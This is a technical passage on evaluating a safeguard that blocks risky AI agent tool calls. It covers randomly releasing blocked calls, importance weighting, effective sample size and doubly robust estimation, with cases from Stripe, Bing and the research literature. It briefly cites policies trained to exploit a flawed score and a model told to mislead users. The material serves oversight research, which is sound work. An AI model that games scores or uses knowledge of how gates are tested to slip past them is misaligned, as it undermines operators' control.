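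If the true release probability is p but the log records p′, the estimate will on average be p/p′ times the true figure. Suppose staff watch the released calls and stop half of them, at random, before they take effect. About 300 run and 3 do harm. Dividing 3 by the recorded propensity of 0.05 gives 60 extra harms instead of 120. If staff stop the calls that look most dangerous, the estimate falls further and no single factor corrects it. Either way, the forecast would be too low, because nobody would be watching like this once the looser gate was in general use.

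*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of this problem in Microsoft's Decision Service, a system that chooses website content partly at random and learns from the results. Editors at the news site MSN sometimes locked an article in place, overriding the system's choice. Typical logs then paired the editors' article with the probability of the article the system had chosen. Agarwal and colleagues also found that separate processes updated the stored context after the decision, so the analyst saw different values from those the system had used. The Decision Service therefore records the context, action and probability at the moment of decision and attaches the outcome later.

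Some outcomes take longer to arrive than others. The Decision Service waits for the same fixed period after every decision, then fills in a default, such as zero, if nothing has arrived. For an agent, that period has to be long enough for slow harms to surface. A deleted file may be noticed within the hour, but a leaked credential could take months to discover, and if the period ended first, a default of zero would count the leak as harmless.

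Retries can also make the propensity wrong. If the gate draws afresh each time with a 5% chance of release, an agent that makes ten attempts gets at least one through about 40% of the time, so 0.05 understates the chance that the action happens. Drawing once per session and releasing either all of its band calls or none fixes this. Agarwal and colleagues seed their random number generator with each event's identifier to make every draw reproducible. Seeding it with the session's identifier instead would give every retry in that session the same draw.

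Drawing by session also helps because the outcome then includes any later steps that build on a released call, and because the weight stays at 20. Two separate draws would give a session with two released calls a weight of 400.

### Stripe's fraud filter

Stripe began releasing some blocked payments after its fraud filter had made the data needed to evaluate it unreliable. Michael Manapat describes this with simplified numbers in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about his work there. In his example, the company trains a model on payments from January to September 2013, checks it on October's payments, and begins blocking every payment that scores above 50 out of 100. It leaves out November and December because cardholders need time to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge.

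A year later the company repeats the exercise with the same features and algorithm, and the new model is much worse, first in validation and then in production. The old model had been blocking payments all year, so the new one had to learn from what was left. Fraudsters do adapt, but Manapat doesn't think this explains so large a drop. Stripe also couldn't tell how well the current filter was working, or what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70 after a merchant complained about lost customers. To train a new model or answer either question, it needed to know what payments would have looked like without blocking.

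Stripe's first scheme let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat uses it to estimate recall, the share of all fraud that the filter catches. Out of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go ahead, and 10,000 of these are fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above 50, Stripe lets 5,000 through, and 4,000 of these are fraudulent. Each of those 4,000 represents 20 payments, so the estimated fraud above the threshold is 80,000. Adding the 10,000 below it gives a total of 90,000, so recall is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. Stripe also gives each released payment a weight of 20 when it trains the next model.

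Manapat objects that a flat 5% rate releases payments that score 100, which are almost certainly fraud, as often as payments that score 51, where the filter is little better than chance. He imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month and wants the most information for the money. Stripe's later scheme therefore lowers the release probability as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. For every payment, it logs the score, the release probability, the filter's decision before randomization, and the final action. Each payment that goes ahead gets a weight of one over its release probability.

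A small example from the talk estimates what would happen if Stripe loosened its filter by raising the blocking threshold from 50 to 62. Four payments go ahead, two from below the original threshold with a weight of 1 each, and two from above it with weights of 4 and 5. The payment with a weight of 5, which scored 65, is fraudulent, as is one of the two below the threshold. At 62, the filter would block only the payment with a weight of 5. The estimated share of blocked payments that are fraudulent would rise from 5/9 to 1, and recall would stay at 5/6. Four payments are too few to support a conclusion, but the same calculation on millions of rows can compare any number of thresholds from a single log.

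Under the sloping scheme, the precision and recall that Stripe tracked over a rolling 90 days fluctuated sharply. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates shifted when one such payment entered or left the window.

Releasing every call in the band with the same probability is sometimes better than using a slope. In the variance formula in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, each kind of call contributes its harm rate, h, divided by its release probability, p. To get the most precise estimate of total harm in the band for a given number of expected harms during the trial, the company has to minimise the sum of h/p while holding the sum of h × p fixed, and the solution is the same p for every call. Releasing riskier calls causes more expected harm, but those calls also account for more of the uncertainty, and the two effects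 cancel. A slope makes sense if harms at higher scores are more severe, or if the operator mainly cares about thresholds close to the present one.

Another way to estimate a slope is to randomise the threshold itself. Bottou and colleagues did this on Bing, where an ad had to reach a minimum score to appear above the search results. For five weeks and 22 million result pages, they multiplied the minimum by a random factor that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. They reweighted those pages to forecast the results of a minimum about 18% lower, and the forecast closely matched the results from a second group of pages that ran with that setting. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads at the top of the page but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. The forecasts became much less certain outside the range the random factors covered.

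### Taming large weights

Suppose the coding company releases a smaller share of calls at higher scores. It releases 10% of the 6,000 calls in the band that score up to 0.85, and 1% of the 6,000 that score higher. Of the 600 lower-scoring calls released, 4 do harm. Each counts as 10, so they add 40 to the estimate. Of the 60 higher-scoring calls released, 1 does harm and counts as 100. The estimate is 140 harmful calls, but it would have been 40 if that one call had been harmless, or 240 if one more higher-scoring call had done harm.

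Clipping removes the largest weights. In the version that Bottou and colleagues use, the analyst picks a limit R and replaces each weight w with

w̄ = w if w < R, and 0 otherwise

The estimate becomes (1/n) Σ w̄ᵢ yᵢ. It is steadier but too low on average, because it omits the harm from dropped calls. The missing harm lies between zero and M(1 − W̄), where M is the greatest harm one call can do and W̄ is the average clipped weight. With R at 50, the company drops the upper half of the band and gets an estimate of 40. W̄ is about 0.994, so up to 6,000 harms per million could be missing. An advertiser can often accept a slightly low estimate of clicks, but an operator who clips and ignores the missing harm would be approving the proposal based only on its safer half.

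The two terms still help identify the main source of uncertainty. If most of it comes from the missing part, Bottou and colleagues advise changing the randomisation to cover that part. If most of it comes from the clipped estimate, collecting more data in the same way is enough.

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of calls:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The self-normalised formula corrects for chance variation in how many calls ran. If the 5% draw happens to release 624 calls from the band, their weights add up to 12,480, although the band holds only 12,000. Six harms then give an estimate of 6/624 × 12,000, or about 115, instead of 120. The correction adds little precision for rare harms, and in the example it lowers the standard error only from 47.7 to 47.5. It helps much more with common outcomes, such as the number of harmless calls the looser gate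 would let through. If the company estimates that number from the same 600 releases, the standard error is about 475 with the plain formula and about 47.5 with the self-normalised one.

This introduces a bias towards the average outcome of the calls that the logging policy tends to release, though the bias shrinks as the log grows. Suppose that, with the 10% and 1% release rates, only one call in the band had run. The formula would apply that call's outcome to all 12,000, and ten times out of eleven the call would have come from the safer half.

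### The harm the releases cause

Random release causes some of the harm that the safeguard exists to prevent. In the worked example, six harmful calls go through that the current gate would have blocked, and before the trial nobody could rule out 600. This harm occurs even if the company then rejects the proposal. Stripe could treat fraud as an expense and set a monthly budget for it, but it is harder to put a dollar value on a leaked credential or a lost database.

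The company could release only calls whose effects it can undo or whose worst outcome is minor, but the results would then apply only to those calls. If 3,000 of the 12,000 band calls are irreversible and stay out of the trial, they could still add anywhere from 0 to 3,000 harms per million under the proposed gate. It would be better to change the proposal so that the looser gate still blocks irreversible calls, because the company would then be testing the rule it plans to adopt. Either approach requires someone to judge from the call alone whether its effects are reversible.

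The company could also release the calls in a sandbox, if the sandbox is realistic enough.

A third option is to cap the expected harm, which is the sum of release probability times harm rate over all eligible calls. The company doesn't yet know the harm rate, so without other evidence it has to assume that every released call does harm, and a cap of 10 expected harms then allows only 10 releases. If 100 comparable calls have already run harmlessly in a realistic sandbox, the rule of three puts the harm rate at no more than about 3%, and the same cap allows about 330 releases. It is also sensible to stop the trial early after a set number of harms, but this distorts the simple estimate because the trial tends to stop when the observed rate is high.

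### Collecting data under a safety limit

*Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (Wan, Kveton and Song, 2022) treats the cap as a constraint on the choice of logging policy. It looks for the logging policy that compares two policies most precisely while keeping at least a share 1 − ε of the present policy's value. If nothing is known about outcomes, this limit has to hold in the worst case, and the paper shows that the logging policy must then keep at least 1 − ε of the present policy's probability for every action. When ε is 5%, a gate that now always blocks a band call must still block it at least 95% of the time. The best design under that limit releases exactly 5%, so the scheme in the worked example is already optimal in the paper's sense.

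If earlier evidence shows with high confidence that certain file edits in the band are nearly always harmless, the gate can release those edits more often without exceeding the overall limit. In simulations over 2,000 runs, designs of this kind were more precise than two other safe designs and almost never broke the limit. Splitting traffic evenly between the two policies was slightly more precise when the limit was very tight, but much riskier.

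Chen and colleagues' method handles tasks with many steps and caps the expected cost of data collection at a multiple of the target policy's own expected cost. In simulated grid mazes, it incurred about 15% less cost per episode than running the target policy, while a rival method that ignored cost incurred about 60% more. Their method needed 425 units of cost to reach the accuracy that the target policy reached with 1,000. The cap is less reassuring for a safeguard, because it guarantees only that collecting the data does no more expected harm than switching on the looser gate, which is the step the operator is afraid to take. The method also has to learn the cost of each action from existing data, and a strict gate's log has no such data for the band.

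Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which changes policies in stages. SEA starts with a policy already in use and learns a new one from its log, using recorded propensities. After each round it computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value and an upper confidence bound on the current policy's value. It switches only when the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, and then logs the new policy's actions. They prove that at any given round the chance of switching to a worse policy is at most 2δ, or 10% at their setting of δ = 0.05.

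SEA never fell below its starting policy in tests on text classification and search ranking, but it was sometimes too cautious to be useful. When clicks were almost random, it never left its starting policy on any of the three ranking datasets in 10 million rounds. This avoided a loss on one dataset, where ordinary online learning fell well below the starting policy. On the other two, online learning ended up with better rankings. A variant of SEA that compared estimates without confidence bounds was just as safe in these experiments and often improved sooner, but it has no safety guarantee.

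An operator would have to change SEA's test before using it on a gate. If blocked calls do no harm, a looser gate can't do less harm than the present one, so SEA would never switch. The company could instead require that the upper bound on extra harm stay below its ceiling of 250. It could then raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, release a random few calls from just above the new threshold, and repeat this as long as the bound stays below the ceiling. But Jagerman and colleagues' guarantee applies to each check separately. If the company checks every week, its chance of wrongly loosening the gate at least once in the year could be much higher than 10%.

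## Why the estimates become unstable

In the running example, the company released 5% of the band and estimated 120 extra harms per million calls, with a standard error of about 48. That error is tolerable because no released call has a weight above 20 and several of the calls caused harm. But weights multiply when a session contains several released calls, and a log may contain no harmful calls if harm is rare enough.

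### Variance and effective sample size

The weighted estimate averages n terms of the form w × y, so its variance is the variance of one term divided by n. Write E_L for an average over what the logging policy does and E₁ for an average over what the target policy would do. Then

Var(V̂) = (1/n) × (E_L[w²y²] − V²) = (1/n) × (E₁[w y] − V²)

The second step uses up one factor of w to turn the logging policy's average into the target policy's, and replaces y² with y because y is 0 or 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the general version. The variance therefore depends on the weights of the harmful cases. In the running example, the extra harm is 0.00012 per call and each harmful call has a weight of 20, so the first term is 0.0024. Dividing by a million and taking the square root gives a standard error of 49 per million. (The earlier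 figure of 48 treated the number of harmful calls in the band as fixed.)

The effective sample size summarises the weights without looking at the outcomes. Suppose every outcome has the same variance σ², whatever its weight. A weighted average then has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of calls divided by the mean squared weight. Of the 12,000 calls in the band, 600 have a weight of 20 and 11,400 have a weight of zero. The mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 20, so the effective sample size is 600, which is the number of calls that ran.

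### How weights multiply over an episode

An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the target policy always takes one action in each situation, and the logging policy takes the same action with probability 0.95. A logged episode of H steps matches the target policy at every step with probability 0.95^H. Matching episodes get a weight of 1/0.95^H and all others get zero, so the effective sample size is the expected number of matching episodes.

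| Steps per episode | Weight of a matching episode | What 10,000 episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 5,987 |
| 50 | 13 | 769 |
| 100 | 169 | 59 |
| 200 | 28,500 | 0.35 |

At 200 steps, there is a 70% chance that no episode matches, which makes the estimated harm rate zero. If one episode matches and it did harm, the estimated rate is 2.85, which is impossible because the share of episodes that do harm can't exceed 1. The average estimate over many such logs would still be correct, but an operator has only one log.

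If the operator also changes the model or its prompt, the relevant steps are tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. Small shifts in each token's probability can let a few samples dominate the result, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models on out-of-date samples.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) weighted the records of 500 patients to match a policy that uses a language model to choose treatments. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight, despite a cap of 20 on the ratio at each step. The cap affected 47% of the ratios.

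Estimates can fail even for short episodes if the new policy differs greatly from the logging policy. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes 2,000 word-guessing games, typically about five guesses long, played by a small language model whose output probabilities are known. For a policy close to the logging policy, the effective sample size was 64% of the log, and the estimated score of 0.397 lay between two direct measurements, 0.385 and 0.401. For three policies trained to exploit a flawed score, the effective sample size rounded to zero. It was only 3% for a policy that had legitimately improved at the game, so a very small effective sample size indicates that a policy differs from the logging policy but doesn't show whether it is harmful.

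### For a gate, only band actions count

An operator who changes only the gate avoids most of this problem. The agent's probabilities are the same under both rules, so they cancel, and every step at which both gates would do the same thing contributes a factor of 1. The effective horizon is therefore the number of band actions in the session. A 200-step session with one released band call has a weight of 20, the same as a five-step session with one.

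That number still matters if the gate makes a separate random draw for each call. At a 5% release rate, a session with three released calls has a weight of 20³, or 8,000. The table gives the expected number of sessions in which every band action runs, out of 10,000 that would each contain the stated number of band actions under the looser gate.

| Band actions per session | Separate draws, 5% release | Separate draws, 20% release | One draw per session, 5% release |
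|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 | 500 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 80 | 500 |

Drawing once per session keeps every weight at 20, but it concentrates the released calls in fewer sessions. An agent that goes wrong in one of those sessions can take several band actions in a row without being stopped.

### How much data a given difference requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the required sample size is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two policies are. D is the average of log w over what the target policy would do, and the margin around e^D depends on how much log w varies. The estimate is likely to be close when the sample is well above this size, and badly wrong for at least some outcomes when it is well below.

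If a gate makes a separate 5% draw for each band action, log w is the number of band actions in the session times log 20, so e^D is 20^m, where m is the average number of band actions per session. That is 20 when sessions average one band action and 8,000 when they average three.

The variance formula can give a much larger sample size. Suppose sessions last 50 calls and each call independently has a 1.2% chance of falling in the band, so m is 0.6. Then e^D is only 6, though a variation of one standard deviation between sessions multiplies it by about ten. The mean squared weight is nearly 29,000. Most of that comes from sessions with around ten band calls, which would occur roughly once in 2.5 billion sessions and have a weight of about 10 trillion. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that sample sizes based on the variance are often much larger than necessary.

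Variance estimated from the log itself can be too low. If the log happens to contain no session with an enormous weight, the estimated variance will be small and the effective sample size large, because both are calculated only from the weights in the log.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the same kind of condition also limits how different the two policies can be for a log of a given size. An operator who can't collect more data can therefore propose a smaller change, such as a threshold of 0.82 instead of 0.90.

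### Rare harms

Small weights don't make the estimate reliable if the log contains no harmful events. Suppose one band call in 100,000 leaks a company's source code. Even if the gate let the whole band run, so that every weight was 1, a million logged calls would include only 12,000 band calls, and there would be an 89% chance that none of them leaked code. The estimated leak rate would then be zero, even though the effective sample size was as large as possible.

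For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the divergence using only the cases in which the event happens. When every harmful case has the same weight, the required sample size is roughly that weight divided by the harm rate. In the running example, this is 20 / 0.00012, or about 167,000 calls, which is also the number of calls expected to produce one harmful release. The company's million calls are only about six times the required size.

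*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this rule of thumb with an exact condition: as the log grows, the share of the estimate that comes from any typical harmful case must shrink to zero. In the running example, each harmful call supplies a sixth of the estimate. The paper also notes that if each of n logged cases has probability q of containing the event, the chance of an estimate of zero is (1 − q)^n. With 5% release, the company expects six harmful releases and has a 0.25% chance of seeing none. With 1% release, it expects 1.2 and has a 30% chance of seeing none.

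Engineers who estimate the chance that a structure fails use importance sampling to make failures more common in their simulations than in reality. A safeguard has the opposite effect on its log, because the gate makes harm rarer. Harmful band calls run six times per million in the log but would run 120 times per million under the looser gate. Beh and colleagues prove that when an event is far rarer in the log than under the target policy, there are sample sizes at which running the target policy directly would give a reliable estimate but reweighting the log would not.

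### Remedies and their costs

Clipping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. Other remedies reduce the number of ratios in each product.

**Per-decision weights** multiply each harm only by the ratios up to the step at which it occurred:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ (rᵢ₁ × rᵢ₂ × … × rᵢₜ) yᵢₜ

Here rᵢₜ is the ratio at step t of episode i, and yᵢₜ is the harm at that step. The result is still correct on average, because later actions can't change earlier harm. If a session has three released calls and the first does immediate harm, that harm has a weight of 20 instead of 8,000. The method requires a log that records when each harm occurred, and it doesn't help with harms that come after the last release. *A gated Wordle testbed* explains that normalising the weights separately at each step can introduce bias, because games end at different times and later steps include only the games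 that lasted. The remedy is to keep finished games in the calculation with their final weights and a score of zero.

**Weights on visited states** replace the long product with two ratios. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, compare how often the two policies reach a given state instead of how likely they are to follow a whole path. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, write the weight as

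w(s, a) = [d₁(s) / d_L(s)] × [π₁(a | s) / π_L(a | s)]

where d₁(s) and d_L(s) are the shares of time that the target and logging policies spend in state s. Suppose an agent has production credentials loaded in 3% of steps under the looser gate and 1% in the log. A band call released in that state with probability 5% has a weight of 3 × 20, or 60, however many band calls came before it.

The first ratio is the difficult part, because the analyst has to estimate it. Any error in it biases the harm estimate, a drawback that both Tang and colleagues and Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, identify. The ratio is even harder to estimate for agents. An agent's full state includes its conversation and all its files, so two sessions almost never share one, and an analyst who uses the full state has to compare whole paths again. Summarising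 the state in a few features makes comparison possible but may leave out whatever made a call dangerous. The method also does not fill gaps in coverage (*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, 2026).

**Options** are routines of several steps that a policy chooses as a unit, such as running the tests and fixing what fails. If both policies carry out a routine in the same way, the analyst needs a ratio only for the choice of routine. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) shows that this structure reduces the mean squared error, and adds a statistical test for dropping some weights. The method requires policies that share the same routines, and dropping a weight that mattered introduces bias. A gate that makes its random draw once per session applies the same idea.

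An analyst can also shorten the horizon by evaluating each step separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for each turn of a conversation. It caps the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. But the paper doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run value, and a similar estimate for an agent would miss harm that builds up over several steps.

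### A healthy effective sample size without coverage

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether steadier weights would make estimates from language-model logs reliable. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt. The other four were the same model and prompt with a new random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-5 scored every response, and they treated its scores as the truth. They gave the estimators only some of these scores, along with scores from a judge model about 16 times cheaper.

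Landesberg and Narayan ran 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five shares of GPT-5 scores and 50 random seeds, 16,250 runs in total. They steadied the weights by replacing the raw ones with smoother ones based on the judge's score, blending these to reduce variance and rescaling them to average 1.

| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | After smoothing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
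| Same model and prompt, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% for the three policies that really differed from the logging policy. But the smoothed estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly 47% of the time, compared with 38% for self-normalised raw weights and an expected 50% for guessing.

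Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error:

SE ≥ (σ × α / √(β × n)) × √(1 + χ²)

The limit applies to any chosen region of behavior. α is the share of the target policy's behavior in that region, β is the share of the log in it, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of outcomes there. χ² measures how differently the two policies behave within the region, and is zero if they behave alike. As β approaches zero, the limit grows without bound. Their coverage score is the value of β for the region that contains the most typical 90% of the target policy's responses. They advise against relying on logs alone when the score is below 0.70, a threshold they set for about 5,000 prompts and quality differences of around 0.02. Only the copy of the logging policy scored at least 0.70.

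The bound assumes exact weights, so it doesn't fully explain what happened to the smoothed weights. Setting every weight to 1 would give an effective sample size of 100%, but the estimate would be the logging policy's average. Smoothing may have pushed the estimates toward that average. When the unhelpful policy was left out, the smoothed estimates had a typical error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.022 of a much better method. This would be expected if the remaining policies were of similar quality and all received similar estimates.

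The propensities were also unreliable. The copy of the logging policy should have had an effective sample size of nearly 100% before smoothing, but had 26%. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate this problem from poor coverage. In a simulation with exact weights, however, coverage for the two larger policy changes fell from above 0.8 for sequences of 25 tokens to below 0.01 for 400, so output length can reduce coverage even when the propensities are exact.

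The most accurate method, Direct, ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly. It generates new responses from the target policy, scores them with the judge, and corrects those scores using a sample of GPT-5's scores. A doubly robust version, which adds a weighted correction from the log, reached 94.1%. The difference is tiny, but Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust version to do better. They conclude that the log added noise instead of information where coverage was poor. An operator can't simply use Direct, because generating new behavior from a looser gate means letting the blocked calls run, at least in a sandbox.

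A gate with random releases is a much easier case because it has two possible actions and known propensities. If the region is the released band calls and 1% of band calls do harm, then α is 0.012, β is 0.0006, σ is about 0.1 and χ² is zero. The bound is then 49 harms per million, which matches the earlier standard error.

But the effective sample size can still mislead. Before any releases, the company's log has 988,000 calls with a weight of 1 and 12,000 blocked band calls with a weight of zero. Its effective sample size is 98.8%, even though it contains no outcomes from the band. After the 5% release, the log is far more useful, but its effective sample size drops to about 81%. An overall coverage score could miss the same gap, because the band is only 1.2% of calls and may lie outside the most typical 90% of behavior. The company therefore has to calculate its diagnostics using only calls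 in the band.

### When to stop

The following checks apply only to the band. The Hill index measures how quickly weights become rarer as they get larger, and a value below 2 implies infinite variance. Landesberg and Narayan warn about values between 1 and 2 and advise against acting on offline conclusions when the index is below 1. The other limits come from the calculations for the running example.

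| Check | Running example | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of band call that had no chance of running | none | there are any |
| Average weight | 1, give or take 0.08 | it is outside that range |
| Harmful releases expected if harm were exactly at the ceiling | 12.5 | there are fewer than 3 |
| Effect of changing the outcome of the case with the largest weight | 20 harms per million | it would reverse the decision |
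| Hill index, if the weights have no known maximum | not needed, because the maximum is 20 | it is below 1 |

The first check overrides the others, because good readings on the calls that ran say nothing about a kind of call that never did.

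## Adding a model of what blocked actions would have done

With a 5% random release, the company sees what 600 of the 12,000 band calls did. The other 11,400 stay blocked, but the log still contains the command, the user's request and the session so far for each. Importance sampling does not use this information. A model that uses it to predict harm might give a steadier estimate from the same releases, or an estimate without any releases.

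### Predicting the harm of each blocked call

The direct method estimates harm from a model that predicts the outcome of each action, without importance weights. If ĥ(x, a) is the predicted harm of action a in context x, the estimate is

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π₁(a | xᵢ) ĥ(xᵢ, a)

For the company's gate, the estimated extra harm is the sum of the predictions for the 12,000 band calls. Suppose a model gives 2,000 of them a 5% risk and the other 10,000 a 0.2% risk. The sum is 100 + 20, or 120 extra harms per million calls. The calculation needs no propensities, so the company could run it on its old log.

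The model has to extrapolate to the band, because every call with a recorded outcome in the old log scored 0.80 or less. The usual check is to hide some recorded outcomes and see how well the model predicts them, but those outcomes also come from calls that scored 0.80 or less. A model can therefore pass this check and still be wrong throughout the band, for example if the harm rate jumps at the threshold.

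A model can also go wrong when the log covers the relevant actions, because it fits the most common cases best, whether or not they matter to the target policy. Dudík and colleagues show this with 1.2 million searches in which a partly random policy decided whether a web link, a news item or a film result came first. They fitted a model to 1 million searches and used the rest, in ten equal parts, to estimate the already known value of the policy that had produced the log. With the true value scaled to 1, the direct method gave 1.213, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across the ten parts, while importance weighting gave 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.041. The direct method's estimates varied less but were 21% too high on average, so a small spread does not show that an estimate is accurate.

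### Asking reviewers what would have happened

The company could instead show its engineers the blocked calls and ask what each call would have done. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) calls such a judgment a counterfactual annotation. Its intended annotators are clinicians, who would say how a patient might have fared under another treatment.

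Adding annotated cases to the log as if they were new cases biases the estimate, even if every annotation is correct. Tang and Wiens give an example with two situations that come up equally often. The outcome is always 1 in the first and always 0 in the second, regardless of the action, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The log holds one case of each. An expert correctly annotates the case from the first situation, saying that the other action would also have led to 1. Adding this annotation as a third case makes the first situation look twice as common as the second, and the estimate becomes 2/3. A company would make the same mistake if its reviewers annotated the most alarming blocked calls and an analyst added their answers to the log as new cases.

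Their remedy gives each logged case a total weight of 1, shared between its own outcome and any annotations, so the mix of situations stays the same. The proposed gate would certainly have let a blocked call in the band run, so the annotation replaces the recorded outcome of blocking it. If reviewers annotate the whole band, the method reduces to the direct method, with the reviewers' judgments serving as the model.

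Tang and Wiens tested this in a simulator of sepsis patients, using 50 logs of 1,000 episodes each. They also measured how often each estimate correctly showed whether a new policy was better than the old one.

| Annotations | Typical error | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Perfect, added as new episodes | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Perfect, with shared weights | 0.013 | 95.7% |
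| Describe what follows under the old policy, with shared weights | 0.070 | 86.8% |
| The same, after a correction for the difference between policies | 0.028 | 90.1% |

The simulator supplied the annotations, so these figures don't measure how accurate clinicians would be. The fourth row matters for agents because, in a task with many steps, an annotation has to cover everything that happens after the action under the new policy. An engineer reviewing a blocked call will probably imagine the agent continuing under the current gate. The correction in the last row comes from a model of the environment fitted to the log, but a strict gate's log has no band outcomes to fit.

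When none of the calls in the band has run, reviewers' errors also directly affect the estimate. If 120 of the 12,000 calls are harmful, a reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of the harmless calls as harmful adds about 119 false harms, roughly doubling the estimate. A reviewer who misses half the harmful calls lowers it by 60.

### Correcting the predictions with released calls

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the released calls to correct it:

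V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π₁(a | xᵢ) ĥ(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (yᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The second part is the importance weight times the residual, which is the recorded harm minus the predicted harm. In the running example, suppose the model predicts 120 harms in the band and 6 among the 600 calls that ran. If 6 of those calls did harm, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 120. If 8 did, the correction is 20 × (8 − 6) = 40, and the estimate rises to 160. If a different model predicts half as much harm everywhere, the estimate starts at 60, with 3 harms predicted among the calls that ran. If 6 of those calls did harm, the correction is 20 × (6 − 3) = 60, and the estimate is again 120.

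To see why this works on average, take one band call with true harm rate h and predicted harm ĥ. The gate releases it with probability p, and the log records that probability as p′. A blocked call contributes ĥ, and a call that runs contributes ĥ + (y − ĥ)/p′. The average contribution is therefore

ĥ + (p / p′)(h − ĥ) = h + (1 − p / p′)(ĥ − h)

The last term is the bias. It is the product of the error in the propensity and the error in the prediction, so it is zero if either error is zero. This is why the estimator is called "doubly robust". The derivation treats ĥ as fixed, so the analyst has to fit the model on different cases from the ones used to correct it.

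In an earlier example, staff stopped half the released calls at random, so the true release probability was 2.5% but the log recorded 5%. The table gives the average estimate with and without this mistake when the true figure is 120.

| Harms the model predicts in the band | Direct method | Doubly robust, propensity correct | Doubly robust, propensity recorded as double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (importance weighting alone) | 0 | 120 | 60 |
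| 60 | 60 | 120 | 90 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 480 | 480 | 120 | 300 |

A decent model halves the damage from the wrong propensity. A very poor one makes it worse than using no model.

The doubly robust estimator does not help when the log has no overlap. In the company's old log, no band call ever ran, so there are no residuals to weight and the correction is zero. The formula returns the model's total, whether that is 60 or 480. Similarly, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) note in *CANDOR* that if a hospital has never prescribed a new drug, no off-policy evaluation method can reliably assess a policy that recommends it.

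### How much the correction has helped

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, compared the three estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each item, they picked a label at random, recorded whether it was right, and hid the answer for every other label. They then estimated a classifier's error rate, which they could check against the full data. These are the typical errors on three of the nine:

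| Dataset | Items | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Nearly all of the direct method's error was bias, which more data from the same log would not remove. It still beat importance weighting on the two smallest datasets, because the weighted estimates were so noisy. The doubly robust estimator was best or close to best throughout, though on some datasets the model did not help. The second test was to estimate the average number of visits to a web portal from a deliberately skewed sample of its 3.9 million users. Adding a model reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average.

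Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, choose the model that gives the final estimate the least variance, rather than the one that is most accurate overall. When the target policy always takes the same action, they fit the model to the logged cases with that action and weight each case by (1 − p)/p², where p is the probability that the logging policy took the action. If the company releases 10% of the lower half of the band and 1% of the upper half, a released call from the upper half counts 110 times as much in the fit as one from the lower half. With a flat 5% release, all the weights are equal, so the result is the same as an unweighted fit.

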